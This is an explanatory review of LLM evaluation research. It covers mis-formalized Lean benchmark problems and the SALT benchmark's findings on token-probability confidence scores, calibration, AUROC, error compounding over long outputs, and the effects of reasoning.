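*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems. One exercise was about finite-dimensional vector spaces, but the Lean version left out "finite-dimensional". Other errors come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five collections. For 398 warnings, a program could prove the fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement. Many of the versions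 overlap, so these counts are not error rates.

Such faults can lower or raise scores. After the researchers corrected 20 flawed statements that were impossible to prove, two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected ones. In another case, an AI system solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and people noticed the faulty translation only when they saw how trivial the proof was. If a model was 90% confident of solving Erdős's problem and submitted that proof, the kernel would label it "right" but a mathematician would label it "wrong".

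Checking the translation into Lean is hard in the same way as scoring free text, because someone has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 university-level statements and notes that one statement can have several faithful Lean versions, with no standard one to compare against.

In September 2026, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the two don't correspond. This doesn't undermine the Lean proof of its formal statement, but it means that whether Lean's kernel accepts that proof can't be used as the correctness label for a confidence score on the written one.

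### One permitted output

Amit and colleagues avoid both kinds of gap by using tasks that have exactly one correct output. A program generates each task of their benchmark, SALT, together with its solution. SALT stands for "Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target". They tested over 50 models, from 0.5 billion parameters to large commercial systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The main analysis covers six tasks:

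| Task | What the model writes | Outputs | Units per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 300 | 2.9 |
| Code | What a given Python function returns | 148 | 13 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a text, in order | 300 | 20 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from some formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 29 |
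| DNA translation | The matching letter for each letter of a sequence | 300 | 97 |

The researchers report two more tasks, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, separately because not all models completed them. Some of the outputs are short. The matrix products average fewer than three numbers, but they count as much in the overall results as the DNA sequences because the researchers average over tasks.

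A unit is the smallest part of an output that means something alone, and a line is a larger group of units. In a matrix product, each entry is a unit and each row is a line. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an output has four units on two lines, and the model writes 55 instead of 50 for one unit. Three of the four units are right, one of the two lines is right, and the output as a whole is wrong. A unit is right only if it matches exactly, so if the correct unit is 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong, even though they share most of their characters with it.

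Outputs of the wrong length are harder to score because SALT compares units by position. If the model leaves out the 19 and writes 22, 43, 50, the program compares these with 19, 22, 43 and marks all three wrong. An appendix reports results from the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm instead, which allows gaps and finds the arrangement with the most matches. It would match all three numbers and count only the 19 as missing. Using it raised measured accuracy on every task, most clearly in logic.

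The researchers kept the strict comparison for their main results. They argue that alignment can lower precision, the share of written units that are right, but their example doesn't show this. When the correct output is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3, they say alignment lowers precision from 50% to 40%. But both written units match after alignment, so by their own definition precision rises to 100%. They argue more convincingly that a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

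The choice of comparison matters for confidence as well as accuracy. A model that leaves out the 19 may still be very sure of 22, 43 and 50, which are correct values that each appear one place too early. Strict comparison counts this one omission as three confident errors. The labels in SALT are exact, but they don't always mark the unit where the model went wrong.

### Ranking across outputs and within one

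A confidence score can separate good outputs from bad ones without showing which part of an output is wrong. Suppose a model computes two matrix products, one easy and one hard, with ten entries each. It gets nine entries right in the easy product and one right in the hard one. Every entry in the easy product has a confidence score of 0.9, and every entry in the hard one has a score of 0.3.

Pooling all twenty entries gives 10 right and 10 wrong, or 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right entry is from the easy product and the wrong one from the hard product, so the right entry scores higher. In one pair the order is reversed, and the other 18 are ties:

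$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{81 + 18/2}{100} = 0.90$$

Within either product, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50. The score is very useful for deciding which product to recompute, but it can't identify the single wrong entry in the easy one. Amit and colleagues use macro-AUROC for the value pooled across outputs and micro-AUROC for the value within single outputs.

For many models, micro-AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7, often close to chance. Macro-AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for units, while calibration changed less between the two levels. The AUROC gap was small for DNA and large for the word lists, where one missed word shifts all the later ones, so strict comparison may explain part of the gap. Length may also raise macro-AUROC for lines, because a long line is less likely to be completely right and multiplying token probabilities also gives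 it a lower score.

### The best confidence scores

In one comparison, eight scores based on token probabilities did significantly better than P(True) and stated confidence in both calibration and ranking.

The sum of the log-probabilities was the best score for ranking. It orders units in the same way as the product of their token probabilities, which makes sense for short units because a single doubtful token can make the whole unit wrong. For example, if a number consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the product is about 0.50, while the highest token probability is 0.99. For calibration, several scores were almost equally good. The main text reports the highest token probability as the best by a tiny margin, but the appendices report perplexity as the best.

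However, the calibration results depend on correcting the scores afterwards. The most effective correction sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin, measured on labelled outputs from the same model, task and prompt. This lowers ECE but worsens ranking. For example, if right units score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, and both fall into the same bin, they all get the same value and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. The researchers report each metric with the correction that suits it best, so readers should not expect one score to achieve both the reported calibration and ranking.

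Without a correction, calibration got worse as the output went on. For the average token probability, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end.

### Earlier errors and length

Models made more mistakes later in their outputs. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that mistakes cause further mistakes, because a hard task produces errors both early and late.

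To test the cause, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own DNA outputs, replacing some correct letters with wrong ones or wrong letters with correct ones. They then had the models write a later letter again. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so the edits didn't change the right answer.

Adding errors to a model's earlier output lowered the probability of a correct next letter by 0.23 on average, and correcting errors raised it by 0.12. The share of correct letters in the whole preceding output mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

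Length had a separate effect. The estimated probability that the next letter was right fell from 0.92 at the start to 0.23 at the longest lengths tested when all earlier letters were correct, and from 0.25 to 0.02 when they were all wrong. On average, 95% of the decline occurred within about the first 67 letters. The researchers treat length as a limited background effect because the decline levels off, but a fall of 0.69 when all earlier letters are correct is large. They did not vary length experimentally, so other differences between early and late positions may contribute.

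### More accurate, but worse at ranking

Amit and colleagues also compared ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same design and size, and tried prompting the ordinary models to think step by step. According to the main text, reasoning raised precision by 78%, improved ECE by 61% and lowered AUROC by 23%. An appendix gives much smaller median changes for ECE and AUROC, with reasoning models improving ECE by about 16% and lowering AUROC by about 5%. Step-by-step prompts alone lowered AUROC by about 2%, and using both lowered it by 11.6%.

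These are relative changes. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, since a 5% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.67, while a 23% loss would lower it to 0.54, barely better than chance.

The improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for precision, reasoning changed ECE by only 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.049. But among the 16 models with a precision of at least 0.6, the more accurate ones were worse calibrated.

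AUROC can fall without a model getting worse at judging its answers. Suppose all correct units score 0.9, two wrong units score 0.5 and the other two wrong units score 0.9. The AUROC is 0.75. If reasoning corrects the two units that scored 0.5 and raises their scores to 0.9, only the confident errors remain and AUROC falls to 0.50, although the output has improved and no other score has changed.

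The timing of the measurement may matter too. SALT scores only the tokens of the final answer, which are often predictable after a long chain of thought. Agreement between repeated answers, which Müller and colleagues found well calibrated, might rank the units better, but SALT doesn't test it.

### What exact labels rule out

For random label errors, an appendix to SALT reaches the same result as Ielanskyi and colleagues. If equal numbers of answers are right and wrong, mislabeling 10% of them at random lowers a perfect AUROC to 0.90. The appendix adds that, in the worst case, $e$ wrong labels out of $N$ can change AUROC by up to $2e/N$ whatever its true value, so one badly placed error among 100 labels can shift it by 0.02. The appendix doesn't cover ECE.

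Random noise of this size is too small to explain the weak claim-level results for long answers. Scoring claims by their support in other responses gave an AUROC of 0.69 on science and geography questions. If about 70% of claims were true and 10% of labels were randomly wrong, the AUROC without label noise would be about 0.75. SALT has no such noise, and ranking single units is still difficult. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from the models and their confidence scores, although systematic labeling errors could distort the claim-level results more than random ones.

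SALT is less informative about which confidence score to use on other benchmarks. The scores ranked similarly on SALT's lines and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. The rankings on SALT and MMLU-Pro agreed only weakly.

Free text differs even more from SALT, which permits no paraphrase and requires no judgment to score. When only one continuation is correct, a low token probability usually means that the model is unsure of the content. In an essay on why the Apollo programme ended, many good openings share the probability, so a token can have a low probability even when the model is sure of the content. Token probabilities may therefore measure uncertainty best on outputs that a program can already check.
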